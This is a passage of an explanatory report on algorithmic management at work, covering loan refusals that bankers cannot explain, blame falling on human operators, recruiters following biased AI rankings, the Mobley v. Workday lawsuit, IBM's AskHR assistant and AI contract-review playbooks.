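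A customer who is refused a loan asks why, and what would change the decision. The banker may see only the AI's refusal, or a brief warning such as "multiple high-risk factors". A loan officer in the study recalled two friends in very similar situations. One got a loan and the other didn't, and he could only say he didn't know why and was sorry.

The banker can do very little to change the system's result. Two of the finance workers, both branch managers, described bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. They thought the system had missed these circumstances, and it gave them few ways to record an exception or modify the result. A junior banker who escalated such a case to the branch manager might therefore reach someone with no more power to fix it. The interviews don't establish whether anyone higher in the bank could fix it.

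Better explanations would help some customers. In the design exercise, the loan officer wanted to change one input at a time and see whether the decision changed. He also wanted measures he already used with borrowers, such as the share of income that goes to debt payments. Suppose the bank's limit is 40%, and a customer earning $5,000 a month pays $2,250 towards debts, which is 45%. A banker who could see this would tell the customer to cut the payments by $250 a month and apply again.

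But nobody can undo a past bankruptcy. That customer needs someone who can consider why it happened and make an exception, and a clearer explanation of the refusal would not provide this. Banks have reasons to limit exceptions, since bankers might excuse bankruptcies only for customers they like. One of the bankers also credited the system with doing their old work much faster and in larger quantities.

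Newer software can also miss the circumstances of a case. In *Context Collapse*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professionals who used tools such as ChatGPT and found that the output often did not account for their particular work. These professionals had found ways to work around the problem, whereas the banker, who has a similar complaint, cannot rewrite the refusal.

### Who gets the blame

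Blame often falls on the person nearest to an automated system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person with limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology. Lee and colleagues did not ask any customers, so their study does not show whether customers who question the banker also blame the banker.

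One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it. This was a mistake, but the aircraft's design made it harder to correct. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

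Elish argues that the rules themselves direct blame towards the operator, which makes this more than ordinary scapegoating. Under American certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. A bank could similarly reason that if its underwriting software applied the criteria as designed, a customer must be angry because the employee explained the decision poorly.

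The comparison has limits. The pilots could have saved the plane, but the banker may be unable to change the refusal. The banker also has to explain refusals that are correct. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, while a wrongly refused loan usually attracts no publicity.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with about 1,800 participants on how people assign blame. Participants read about a two-member team that handled bank loans and had made an error, such as lending unlawfully or misfiling applications. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system. Participants then divided responsibility between the two members on a scale of 0 to 100. The person received 7 to 14 points more when working with AI than with a human colleague, even when participants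 imagined themselves in that person's position.

In one experiment, participants' belief that the AI had less freedom to act accounted for about 44% of the difference. By that logic, customers should blame a banker less if they know how little the banker could do. The experiments did not test this, because the scenarios described joint work. Participants also had to divide all the responsibility between the two team members, so they could not blame the bank.

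Workers may feel less responsible when they have no choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone. In each emergency the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them available. After a final crash that no action could prevent, people with one option felt less responsible than those with more. People with two options felt about as responsible as those with six.

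The group with one option also made the most correct decisions, because the AI had always left the right action available until the final crash. Restricting choice can therefore be worthwhile if the system is very reliable. Giving the banker one alternative, such as sending a refused application to a human underwriter, might be enough to restore a sense of responsibility, but only if that alternative could change the result.

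### Having to defend an override

A recruiting director in Lee and colleagues' study could still reject the system's recommendation, but once it appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." People had to explain to the team why they disagreed with the system, but had little to explain when they followed it.

Having to defend each departure from an AI recommendation can discourage workers from overriding it, even when no rule forbids overrides. Suppose a recruiter doubts ten recommendations out of 100, and defending each departure takes half an hour. Challenging all ten would take five hours. If accepting a bad recommendation has no consequences for the recruiter, they may challenge only the two they can easily prove wrong. The employer then sees that the recruiter accepted 98% of the recommendations and may conclude that the system is nearly always right.

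The interviews cannot show how common this burden is. Lee and colleagues counted a recommendation system as a "manager" only if the workplace expected people to follow it and to justify any departure, so the burden was part of their definition. The interviews also cannot show how often recruiters follow such advice, but other researchers have measured that directly. The recruiting director's account does show how the burden works in one office.

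Requiring reasons for an override can be sensible. The Boston Housing Authority staff who bent the rules for favoured tenants would have found that harder if they had needed to defend each exception. Overrides can also affect colleagues. The supply-chain analyst complained that when people ignore the schedule, "it breaks everything for everyone else."

A problem arises when workers must justify overriding an AI recommendation but not following it. By contrast, *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial of a risk-prediction tool, explains that American child-protection law requires agencies to have evidence other than the algorithm's output before they investigate a report of alleged maltreatment, so a worker who wants to act on a high score needs independent grounds. In the trial, workers still made the decisions, and the tool helped them work through additional information about families.

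An employer could copy part of this with little extra work by asking staff to explain a random one in 20 of the recommendations they accept. For the recruiter, that would mean about five explanations per 100 recommendations. Staff would then have some reason to examine a recommendation before accepting it.

### Why one schedule is not enough to challenge

A crew member at the chain wanted to know why one colleague was "always, always at the bar" when three people started at the same time. He suspected the system favoured whoever was faster or better, but he couldn't check.

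A single day's schedule would give him almost no evidence of a rule. If the system assigned three people to three stations at random, the colleague would have a one-in-three chance of working at the bar on any shift, but only a 1 in 59,049 chance of working there ten shifts in a row. Ten such schedules would therefore be strong evidence of a rule.

The rule may still be fair despite this pattern, since the chain may have good reason to put its fastest worker at the bar when it is busy. But if that worker gets all the practice, the others may never catch up. An accurate explanation of Tuesday's schedule, such as that this colleague had the highest speed score, would not address that complaint. An appeal against Tuesday's schedule might win the crew member one shift at the bar but leave the rule in place.

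Lee and colleagues concluded that workers needed to see the criteria, the data behind them and the results over time. They also recommended letting workers challenge recurring patterns collectively. This makes sense because employees who may each know only their own shifts can compare records.

### The conversations that scheduling replaced

Before the software arrived, workers could ask managers and colleagues why they had a particular task, negotiate an exception and learn how the workplace operated. The same crew member said he missed these connections because there was now "so much less interaction."

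These conversations also served as informal escalation. Someone who wanted a turn at the bar could ask the manager, who could change the schedule and would learn that people were unhappy with it. A weekly visitor who checks only whether staff follow the schedule may neither change it nor learn that they are unhappy. After a visit, the crew followed the system for a while, then went back to their own arrangements. This gave them some discretion in practice, but no agreed way to improve the schedule.

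Software does not always remove the manager's role. Cheon and Erickson found in *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) that managers in heavily tracked warehouses still acted as "context probers", and that workers used online communities to make sense of the system. Such communities can help a worker understand a decision but have no power to change it.

### How common the pattern is

The best available check is a much larger OECD survey, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, which covers more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. It asked about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, and some of that software does not use AI.

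Among managers who used such software, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. Two of the banker's difficulties are therefore fairly common, though the same managers may have reported both. The survey did not establish how many managers had to explain decisions they could not change.

The managers also reported benefits, with about 60% saying the tools had improved their decisions, partly by giving them more information and autonomy. The two groups are in different positions, which may explain why this seems to contradict the interviews. A manager who uses software to schedule other people may gain control, while the people on the schedule lose it.

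Evidence from workers is mixed as well. In *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026) compared workers across the European Union. They found that some forms of digital monitoring and algorithmic management were associated with less autonomy and more intense work, but almost only in central and eastern member states. In western states, the software generally made no difference to job quality, which they attribute to labour-market institutions that prevent the harm. The regions also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove this explanation, but it is evidence that such software need not reduce workers' autonomy.

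## Recruiters who choose from an AI-ranked list

A recruiter who works from a ranked list often has no chance to depart from the software's recommendations, because the software sorts the applications first and the recruiter reads only those at the top. The recruiting director could depart from a recommendation, but had to defend doing so each time.

### From 400 applications to 20

Suppose the shop advertises for a customer-service supervisor and receives 400 applications. A typical screening tool handles them in four steps.

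1. It rejects applicants who give the wrong answer to a required question, such as whether they have the right to work in the country.
2. It extracts the text of each remaining CV.
3. It gives each CV a score for how well it matches the job description.
4. It sorts the CVs by score and shows the recruiter the list, or only the part above a cut-off.

A language model can produce the score by turning each document into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists. The tool then compares the job description's list, *a*, with the CV's list, *b*, using their cosine similarity:

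(*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the job description is (3, 4), a CV at (4, 3) scores (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, and a CV at (5, 0) scores 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) used this method to simulate screening with three language models, keeping the top 10% of CVs. The score measures how closely a CV resembles the job description, which is only a rough guide to how well the applicant would do the job.

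Every step involves human judgement, but mostly not the recruiter's. A manager chooses the required questions and writes the job description, the vendor chooses the model, and whoever sets up the tool chooses the cut-off. The recruiter's discretion usually begins with the list.

Suppose the recruiter reads only the top 20 CVs. One applicant has run a hotel's complaints desk for six years under the job title "guest relations lead". The tool ranks this CV 150th, although a careful reader would have put it in the top five. The recruiter could reject a weak candidate whom the tool had wrongly put in the top 20, but cannot correct this error because they never see the CV.

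Reading all 400 CVs at a minute each would take nearly seven hours. Reading 20 more, drawn at random from the other 380, would take 20 minutes. The hotel applicant would have only a 1 in 19 chance of having their CV read by a person, but the sample would help the shop check its ranking. If 19 of the 380 deserved an interview, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 65% of the time.

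Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review, and take this as a sign that human involvement is common. But a company whose recruiters read only the top 20 applications on an AI-ranked list could truthfully answer that people review its applications.

### Following a biased recommendation

Wilson and colleagues tested whether people correct a biased tool when they can see every candidate. Their 528 participants, recruited online in the United States, chose people to interview for 16 occupations. Each participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three. Two candidates were white, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers had checked that the first four had work histories of similar quality. Participants who picked three of those four had to favour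 one group.

Each participant first chose without AI, then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or completely biased. The moderate bias matched what the researchers had measured in the three language models, or reversed it. These are the results for the eight well-paid occupations:

| AI recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Chance that a participant favoured white candidates |
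|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Completely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Completely biased towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

When the AI's recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices showed almost exactly the same bias. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by them. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than without AI.

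It is less clear that the participants were careless. With four equally good candidates, a participant lost nothing by letting the recommendation break the tie. The bias was also hard to notice from one decision, because a fair tool that picked two of the four at random would pick both white candidates one time in six. Someone would have to compare many recommendations to see the pattern, as with the work schedules at the restaurant chain. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, did not want to put all the responsibility on the people who use AI, because its developers know the risks (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025).

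Participants who took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before choosing were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this possible remedy needs another trial.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that professionals followed AI advice far less. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany did as many sums as they could in five minutes and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. In summer 2023, 1,411 HR and banking professionals then chose between pairs of these people as employees or borrowers, and earned more if the person they chose had done well.

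About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Those with an AI were told which kind it was. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI.

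This weak influence still changed which candidates the professionals chose. Those who decided alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove their nationality bias.

The design of the experiments probably explains much of the difference in how closely people followed the AI. The European applicants differed visibly in education, income and interview score, and the professionals had already stated which of these they cared about. The professionals also had an explicit warning that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. People seem to follow a recommendation most closely when they have no strong reason to prefer anyone else. This is common in recruitment, since the 20th and 21st of 400 applicants will often be about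 equally good.

In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described what made overriding difficult. They wanted better guidance on when to override, and they rarely learned whether a past decision had been right. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

### Paying less attention to a better tool

A recruiter may also have less reason to check a tool as it improves. Dell'Acqua explains this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with a model in which checking takes effort. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and checking a CV properly always gives the right answer but takes effort equivalent to 0.2. Checking is then worth 0.8. Following a tool that is 75% accurate is worth 0.75 on average, so the recruiter checks, and every decision is correct. Following a tool that is 85% accurate is worth 0.85, so the recruiter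 stops checking, and the share of correct decisions falls from 100% to 85%.

This depends on the recruiter judging more accurately than the tool. If checking gave the right answer only 80% of the time, its net payoff would be only 0.6. The recruiter would then follow either tool without checking, and the more accurate tool would lead to better decisions.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software-engineering job. They had to judge only the applicants' mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua already knew from their real scores in an international skills survey. Some recruiters had no AI, and others had a tool that was 75%, 85% or 100% accurate. Those with the tool knew its accuracy and practised with it on eight applications, learning after each one whether they had been right.

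Recruiters with any of the tools did better than those without one. Those with the 75% tool did better than those with the 85% tool, but the difference was statistically significant only when Dell'Acqua took into account how confident recruiters were in each decision. It was not significant when decisions were scored only as right or wrong, and those decisions determine whether an applicant gets an interview. The comparison also included only 81 recruiters. The evidence about attention is stronger, because recruiters with the 75% tool spent significantly longer on each application. Most of the weaker tool's advantage came from the more experienced recruiters, as the model would predict if they had more to add.

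The perfectly accurate tool gave the best results, so an employer would be wrong to buy worse software on this evidence. Employers have other ways to keep recruiters attentive, such as hiding the score on a random sample of applications until the recruiter has recorded an opinion.

### Managers who overrule a good test

If a tool is better than the person using it, more overrides mean more mistakes. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) provides the best evidence that this happens in hiring. It examines 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test covered technical skills, personality and how applicants would handle situations at work. An algorithm rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred.

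The main measure of success was how long people stayed. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, and firms spent the first weeks of each job on paid training. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 25% longer. The test therefore gave managers useful information, and they used at least some of it.

Hoffman and colleagues then counted how often each manager hired an applicant over a higher-rated one. Suppose a manager has five green, three yellow and two red applicants and hires two greens and a yellow. Hiring the yellow over the three remaining greens counts as three exceptions. The manager could have made at most 19, by hiring both reds and one yellow, so the exception rate is 3 ÷ 19, or 16%. The average rate in the real data was 22%.

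Managers with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rate was associated with about 6% shorter employment, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers had mostly overruled the test because they had information it didn't capture, their hires should have stayed longer.

The firms might have gained in another way, for instance if managers were choosing people who worked faster but left earlier. Output per hour at the six firms that supplied figures showed no sign of this.

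Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that they could see which applicants managers hired but not which ones received offers. If every green applicant had turned the job down, hiring a yellow would look like an exception even though the manager had no choice. The result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

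These managers also did not supervise the people they hired, who did simple work alone. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's own impressions may be more useful when hiring for skilled jobs or teams. The hotel applicant might do better with a recruiter who has run a complaints desk.

Other field experiments suggest that human judgement is an unreliable benchmark. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) found that recruiters' assessments of applicants showed several cognitive biases that an AI's did not.

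AI can also improve hiring without recommending anyone. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer-service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). In every group, human recruiters assessed the interview and a standardised test and decided whom to hire.

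AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work, and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days than human interviews did. Applicants rated AI and human interviews about equally. Professional recruiters had predicted worse results from the AI. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel suggest that human interviewers vary in how they carry out the same task, and that the AI reduced this variation while still adapting to the applicant.

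The recruiters in this experiment still made the final decision, and they had better information for making it. This supports using AI to collect evidence about applicants, but the experiment did not test what happens when a tool determines which applicants' evidence a recruiter sees.

### Telling a good override from a bad one

A recruiter is right to override the ranking if they know something relevant to the job that the tool missed or misread, but not if they merely prefer someone or trust an impression that does not predict performance. Both kinds of override look the same in the records unless the recruiter writes down a reason at the time.

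How long hires stay can help to separate them. Hoffman and colleagues compared applicants whom a manager had passed over for someone with a lower rating, but who were hired at the same location in a later month, with the people first chosen over them. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, a difference too uncertain to mean much. Greens and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 14% and 12% longer than the red. These comparisons may be slightly unfair to the managers, because firms hired only some of those passed over, perhaps the best ones.

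An employer could make the same comparison and add the recruiters' reasons. Suppose recruiters override the tool 30 times, and the employer later hires 30 of the people the recruiters passed over.

| Group | Hired | Still employed after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides based on a specific fact, such as relevant work under an unusual job title | 12 | 11 (92%) |
| Overrides based on general impression or "fit" | 18 | 10 (56%) |
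| People passed over and hired later | 30 | 24 (80%) |

The breakdown suggests keeping the first kind of override and discouraging the second. An employer who looked only at the total, in which 21 of the 30 overrides (70%) succeeded, might forbid both. With numbers this small, the difference between the two kinds could be luck, so a real employer would need many more cases. The employer should also check whether overrides repeatedly favour people of one race, sex or age, since staying in a job does not show that the selection was fair.

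An employer can judge its rejections this way only if it interviews some low-ranked people. If recruiters read no applications below rank 20, the company will never learn how the hotel applicant would have done. The tool may then seem accurate because nobody tests the cases in which it is wrong.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The hotel applicant receives a polite rejection. It doesn't mention a ranking, so the applicant may well assume that someone read the CV and preferred other people.

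Derek Mobley sued Workday, an American company whose software many employers use to receive and screen applications, in 2023. He said its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, reports his claim that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him.

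One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing makes it unlikely that a person read the application, but it does not show that AI rejected it, since a simple filter on a required question would be just as fast.

Workday denies discriminating and argues that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, allowed the central claims to proceed. She reasoned that if employers had delegated rejecting some applicants and advancing others to Workday, as Mobley alleged, the company could be liable as their agent. She dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. The ruling means that a vendor can't avoid these claims just because employers have formal authority over hiring.

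The remaining claims relied on disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group and the needs of the job do not justify it, even if nobody meant to discriminate. In May 2025 Lin preliminarily approved a collective action on the age discrimination claims. Applicants aged 40 or over could join if they had applied through Workday since September 2020 and its tools had denied them a recommendation. Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications using its software during this period.

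In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). These claims included disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil rights law did not apply. The judge called this argument "odd" because it would apparently expose the company to the laws of every other state and country instead (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

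A refusal to dismiss means only that the claims could succeed if Mobley proves the facts. More than three years after he sued, these rulings had settled who could be responsible for a screening tool but had not determined whether this tool discriminates.

### What an applicant has to know

Applicants need different information for different objections, and the employer or vendor holds nearly all of it.

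| Objection | What the applicant needs to know |
|---|---|
| A required question excluded me by mistake | Which answer caused the rejection |
| The tool misread my CV | What it extracted and how it scored the result |
| Nobody considered my application | Whether a person opened it |
| The tool disadvantages people like me | How often it advances people in different groups |

The last objection is the hardest to support from one person's experience. Suppose a tool advances 10% of applicants under 40 and 5% of those over 40. Younger applicants are twice as likely to advance, but 90% of them and 95% of older applicants receive the same rejection, so an older applicant can infer almost nothing about the cause from receiving one.

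A long run of rejections is better evidence, but still weak. If an applicant had a 5% chance of advancing each time, 100 applications would all be rejected by luck about 0.6% of the time. If the chance was 1%, this would happen about 37% of the time. These figures also assume that each employer decides independently. If many employers use the same software, it may misread a CV in the same way at all of them. Applying to another company, the usual way of getting around a bad decision, may then lead to the same result.

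In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) note that few laws require employers to have these systems audited for discrimination, and argue that greater transparency would help applicants act. Some American states and the EU give people rights over certain automated decisions, but applicants cannot easily use these rights if they don't know software was used.

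The hotel applicant could write to the shop and ask for a person to read the CV. Reading it would take the recruiter a minute and would probably correct the mistake. But if all 380 applicants whose CVs went unread asked, it would take more than six hours, and the shop bought the tool to avoid that work. The shop could reasonably limit such requests to people who point to something specific that the tool may have missed, such as an unusual job title. Applicants would also need to know about the ranking before the shop filled the job. Someone who discovers the error a year later may win compensation or get the tool changed for other people, but is unlikely to get that job.

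## HR help desks and contract review built on standard answers

Employers also use AI to answer employees' questions. At IBM, employees ask an assistant called AskHR about pay or leave. Legal departments can use AI to compare each new contract with the terms the company usually accepts. Both kinds of tool apply written policy to individual requests and pass the difficult ones to a person.

### What AskHR does

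IBM, an American technology company with about 270,000 employees, sells the software behind AskHR, so it has a commercial interest in the figures it publishes. IBM also commissioned the most detailed outside account, Futurum Research's *IBM as Client Zero* (2026), and supplied information for it, although Futurum kept editorial control.

Employees can use AskHR to ask where to find a payslip, check the sickness policy, request a letter confirming their employment or book holiday. Managers can use it to transfer an employee, start a promotion or change someone's pay. IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI* explains that a language model first classifies the message and sends it to the relevant HR area, such as benefits or payroll. The software then carries out one of about 80 automated tasks or writes an answer. Human advisers handle more complex needs.

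IBM has organised these advisers around employees' problems instead of the usual HR departments. In an example from HRM Asia's *IBM CHRO*, a manager who asks about a low-performing employee may reach an expert in creating learning plans. HFS Research reports that the average grade of IBM's HR staff has risen by about two levels as software has taken over routine work, so an employee who reaches a person probably gets someone more knowledgeable than before.

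### What the 94% figure counts

IBM says AskHR handles 94% of what it receives without a person, but accounts differ on what the 94% refers to. In IBM's *Embracing the future of HR by becoming an AI-first enterprise*, HR chief Nickle LaMoreaux applies the figure to 11.5 million "interactions" in 2024 and says the other 6% went to HR specialists. *Transforming HR support* applies it only to "common questions". Futurum applies it to about 16 million inquiries a year, but IBM's *AskHR* describes the 16 million as individual messages.

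Suppose an employee sends ten messages, and after the tenth the assistant passes her to an adviser. The assistant handled 90% of her contact with HR by itself if we count messages, but none of it if we count conversations.

IBM also reports 2.1 million conversations a year. If 6% of those reached a person, 126,000 did. But if the 6% refers to the 11.5 million interactions, there were 690,000 handoffs, and if each came from a separate conversation, about a third of all conversations reached a person. IBM's published figures are compatible with either reading, so the 94% is a poor guide to how often employees need human help.

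Like Intercom's assumed resolutions, the figure may also include people who gave up after a wrong answer.

### What changed for managers

Almost nobody used AskHR when IBM launched it in 2017. LaMoreaux explains that employees could still "walk down the hall" to an HR partner, phone, or send an email and get an answer within 24 hours. In 2018 IBM closed the HR phone line and email address and withdrew dedicated HR partners from 21,000 first-line managers.

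Satisfaction with IBM's HR department fell after the change. Fortune (2024) gives a score of +19 before the change and −35 within a year, but describes them as different measures, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The score has since risen to +74. IBM now advises other companies to start with a small pilot.

IBM reports that 99% of managers use AskHR, but this is weak evidence that the service improved, because the company has closed the alternatives. The satisfaction score is better evidence. IBM attributes the recovery partly to giving managers faster access to a live expert. The other two reasons it gives are that AskHR began to complete routine tasks immediately and that generative AI made it more useful.

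IBM says that managers now complete HR transactions 75% faster and that HR's operating costs fell by 40% over four years.

### An unusual request for leave

Suppose an employee's brother begins ten weeks of hospital treatment. She wants to leave at noon every Thursday to drive him there, and to make up the hours on other days. The company's policy gives carers whole days off to look after a child, parent or spouse, but doesn't mention siblings or afternoons off.

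An assistant like AskHR would classify her request as a question about leave, find the policy and reply that it does not cover her brother. It might then offer to book ten days of holiday. If she accepts, the system records a completed transaction, although she has used ten full days of holiday when she only needed the afternoons.

If she asks for a person instead, an adviser may be able to solve her problem within the rules, using a flexible-working policy that the assistant missed. But if no policy fits, she needs someone who can make an exception. IBM's accounts describe what its advisers know, but not whether they may depart from policy. If they can neither approve the Thursdays nor take the request to someone who can, the handoff gives her no way to get an exception.

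Her manager might agree. Before 2018, an IBM manager who was unsure could have asked an HR partner, who might have known the team. Today the manager also starts with AskHR, which may return the same policy.

IBM has also removed some of its rules for rare cases. LaMoreaux describes finding a separate leave policy for employees taking part in the Olympic Games. HR abolished it because so few people would ever use it, and merged more than 25 types of leave into one. This could help the employee with the sick brother, because she would no longer have to fit a narrow category and her manager might be able to approve any good reason. It could also hurt her if the single category has a fixed limit. An Olympic athlete has lost a written entitlement and now depends on somebody's judgement. Whoever simplifies a policy before automating it therefore has to decide who will handle the cases that the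 deleted rules covered.

### Talking to someone before there is a record

Some employees haven't yet decided whether to ask for anything. Someone who suspects a manager of falsifying expenses, for example, may first want to know what would happen if they reported it. In some organisations they can talk to an ombuds, a neutral person outside the management chain who listens in confidence, explains the options and sometimes mediates, but cannot impose a decision.

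*Some Organizational Ombuds (OO) Functions AI Cannot Do* (Rowe, 2026) lists dozens of parts of ombuds work that AI would do badly. Mary Rowe is a conflict-management scholar at MIT. The paper is a draft, and an AI system wrote at least part of it. The byline reads "As seen by AI, 2026 with assistance from Mary Rowe". An AI's account of its own limits is not independent evidence of them, and several of the claims look too strong. For example, the paper asserts that AI cannot adapt its coaching to a visitor's role and personality as the visitor reacts, but offers no test of this.

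Its better arguments concern who controls the system, and would hold however capable the model became. An AI system typically logs what users type, and engineers, administrators and vendors may have some access to the logs, whereas an ombuds can keep control of their own notes. The organisation can quietly instruct its assistant to steer away from criticism of its leaders. It can also decide later to use old conversations in a formal investigation, which a human ombuds could refuse to take part in.

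An organisation could reduce these risks by having an outside body run the assistant and delete its logs, but employees would still have to believe that the logs were being deleted. Rowe points out that people should expect anything they type to be stored, and that this expectation alone makes a conversation feel less informal.

A ticketing system may remove the vague conversation that an employee has with HR before she reports a problem. She mentions to an HR partner in the corridor that things are difficult with her manager, sees how the partner reacts, and decides whether to say more. When she has to type the question into a system that identifies her, there may be a record before she has made that decision. HR departments never offered the confidentiality that an ombuds does, since an HR partner who hears about harassment may have to report it.

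Informal exceptions often begin in the same kind of conversation. According to Rowe, an ombuds may look for a "creative third path that does not yet exist on paper". For the employee with the sick brother, that might be a swap with a colleague who would like Thursday mornings off. The ombuds can also notice that three people from one team have asked for help in a month, and find a way to tell senior managers without naming anyone.

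Informal help goes to people who know whom to ask. The Boston housing staff in Lipsky's example made generous exceptions for the tenants they preferred. An employee who works nights, or in a country where HR has no office, may never have a chance to talk informally with an HR partner. For that employee, an assistant that answers at any hour is a clear improvement, and HRM Asia reports that AskHR works in 52 languages. An assistant may also suit someone who is embarrassed to ask a colleague how long sick pay would last during a depression, or who needs help putting a complaint into words.

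IBM's 2.1 million conversations come to about eight a year per employee. They probably include many questions that people would never have phoned about. But IBM closed the phone line, so the total also includes questions that people would previously have asked by phone, and it doesn't show how many there are of each.

An employer can keep most of both benefits. Before an employee describes a sensitive problem, the assistant could explain what it records and name someone they can talk to without opening a ticket.

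### A liability cap in a contract playbook

Lawyers who review a company's contracts often see the same clauses. Many legal departments therefore write a playbook, which sets out the company's preferred position on each clause, the fallbacks it permits and the approvals it requires. An AI tool can apply the playbook to every incoming contract.

Suppose the shop hires a warehouse company for £10,000 a month, or £120,000 a year. The contract contains a liability cap, which limits how much the warehouse company must pay if, for example, it loses the shop's goods. The shop wants this cap to be high. Its playbook might work like this:

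| Cap in the contract | What the tool does | Who can accept it |
|---|---|---|
| £240,000 or more (preferred position) | Marks the clause as acceptable | Purchasing manager |
| £120,000 to £240,000 (fallback) | Flags it, redrafts it to £240,000 and notes that the fallback is available | Purchasing manager |
| Below £120,000, or unclear | Flags it, redrafts it and sends it to a lawyer | Head of legal |

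The warehouse company's first draft caps its liability at three months' fees, or £30,000. The tool finds the clause, calculates the cap, raises it to £240,000 and alerts the head of legal. If the warehouse company counters with £120,000, the purchasing manager can accept it the same day. Without the playbook, the manager might have waited a week for a lawyer to give the same answer.

This is full escalation, because the playbook names a person who can accept a lower cap. The head of legal might agree to £30,000 because the shop's own insurance covers the goods. The warehouse company also has more power than an employee asking for leave, because it can reject the redraft and negotiate.

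This kind of review is weakest when a clause only appears to satisfy the playbook. Suppose the warehouse company offers to cap its liability at "the fees paid in the 12 months before the claim". A full year's fees would be £120,000, but if the warehouse burns down after one month, the cap is only £10,000, because that is all the shop has paid. A good model may well spot the problem. But if the playbook only requires a check on how many months of fees the cap covers, the tool has no instruction to send the clause to a lawyer. The playbook's author may also have forgotten that the shop stores £600,000 of heaters there every autumn, so even the preferred cap would leave most of the stock unprotected.

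Whoever writes the playbook has much of the real authority over contracts that nobody escalates. The organisation could check a random sample of the clauses the tool accepted, as well as those it flagged.

### How AI affects lawyers' work

AI tools can also find problems that lawyers miss. LawNext (2025) describes a contract-drafting comparison in which AI tools warned that a penalty clause might be unenforceable under New York law and the human lawyers did not. The tools' reliability rates ranged from 44% to 73.3%, and newer models have since replaced them.

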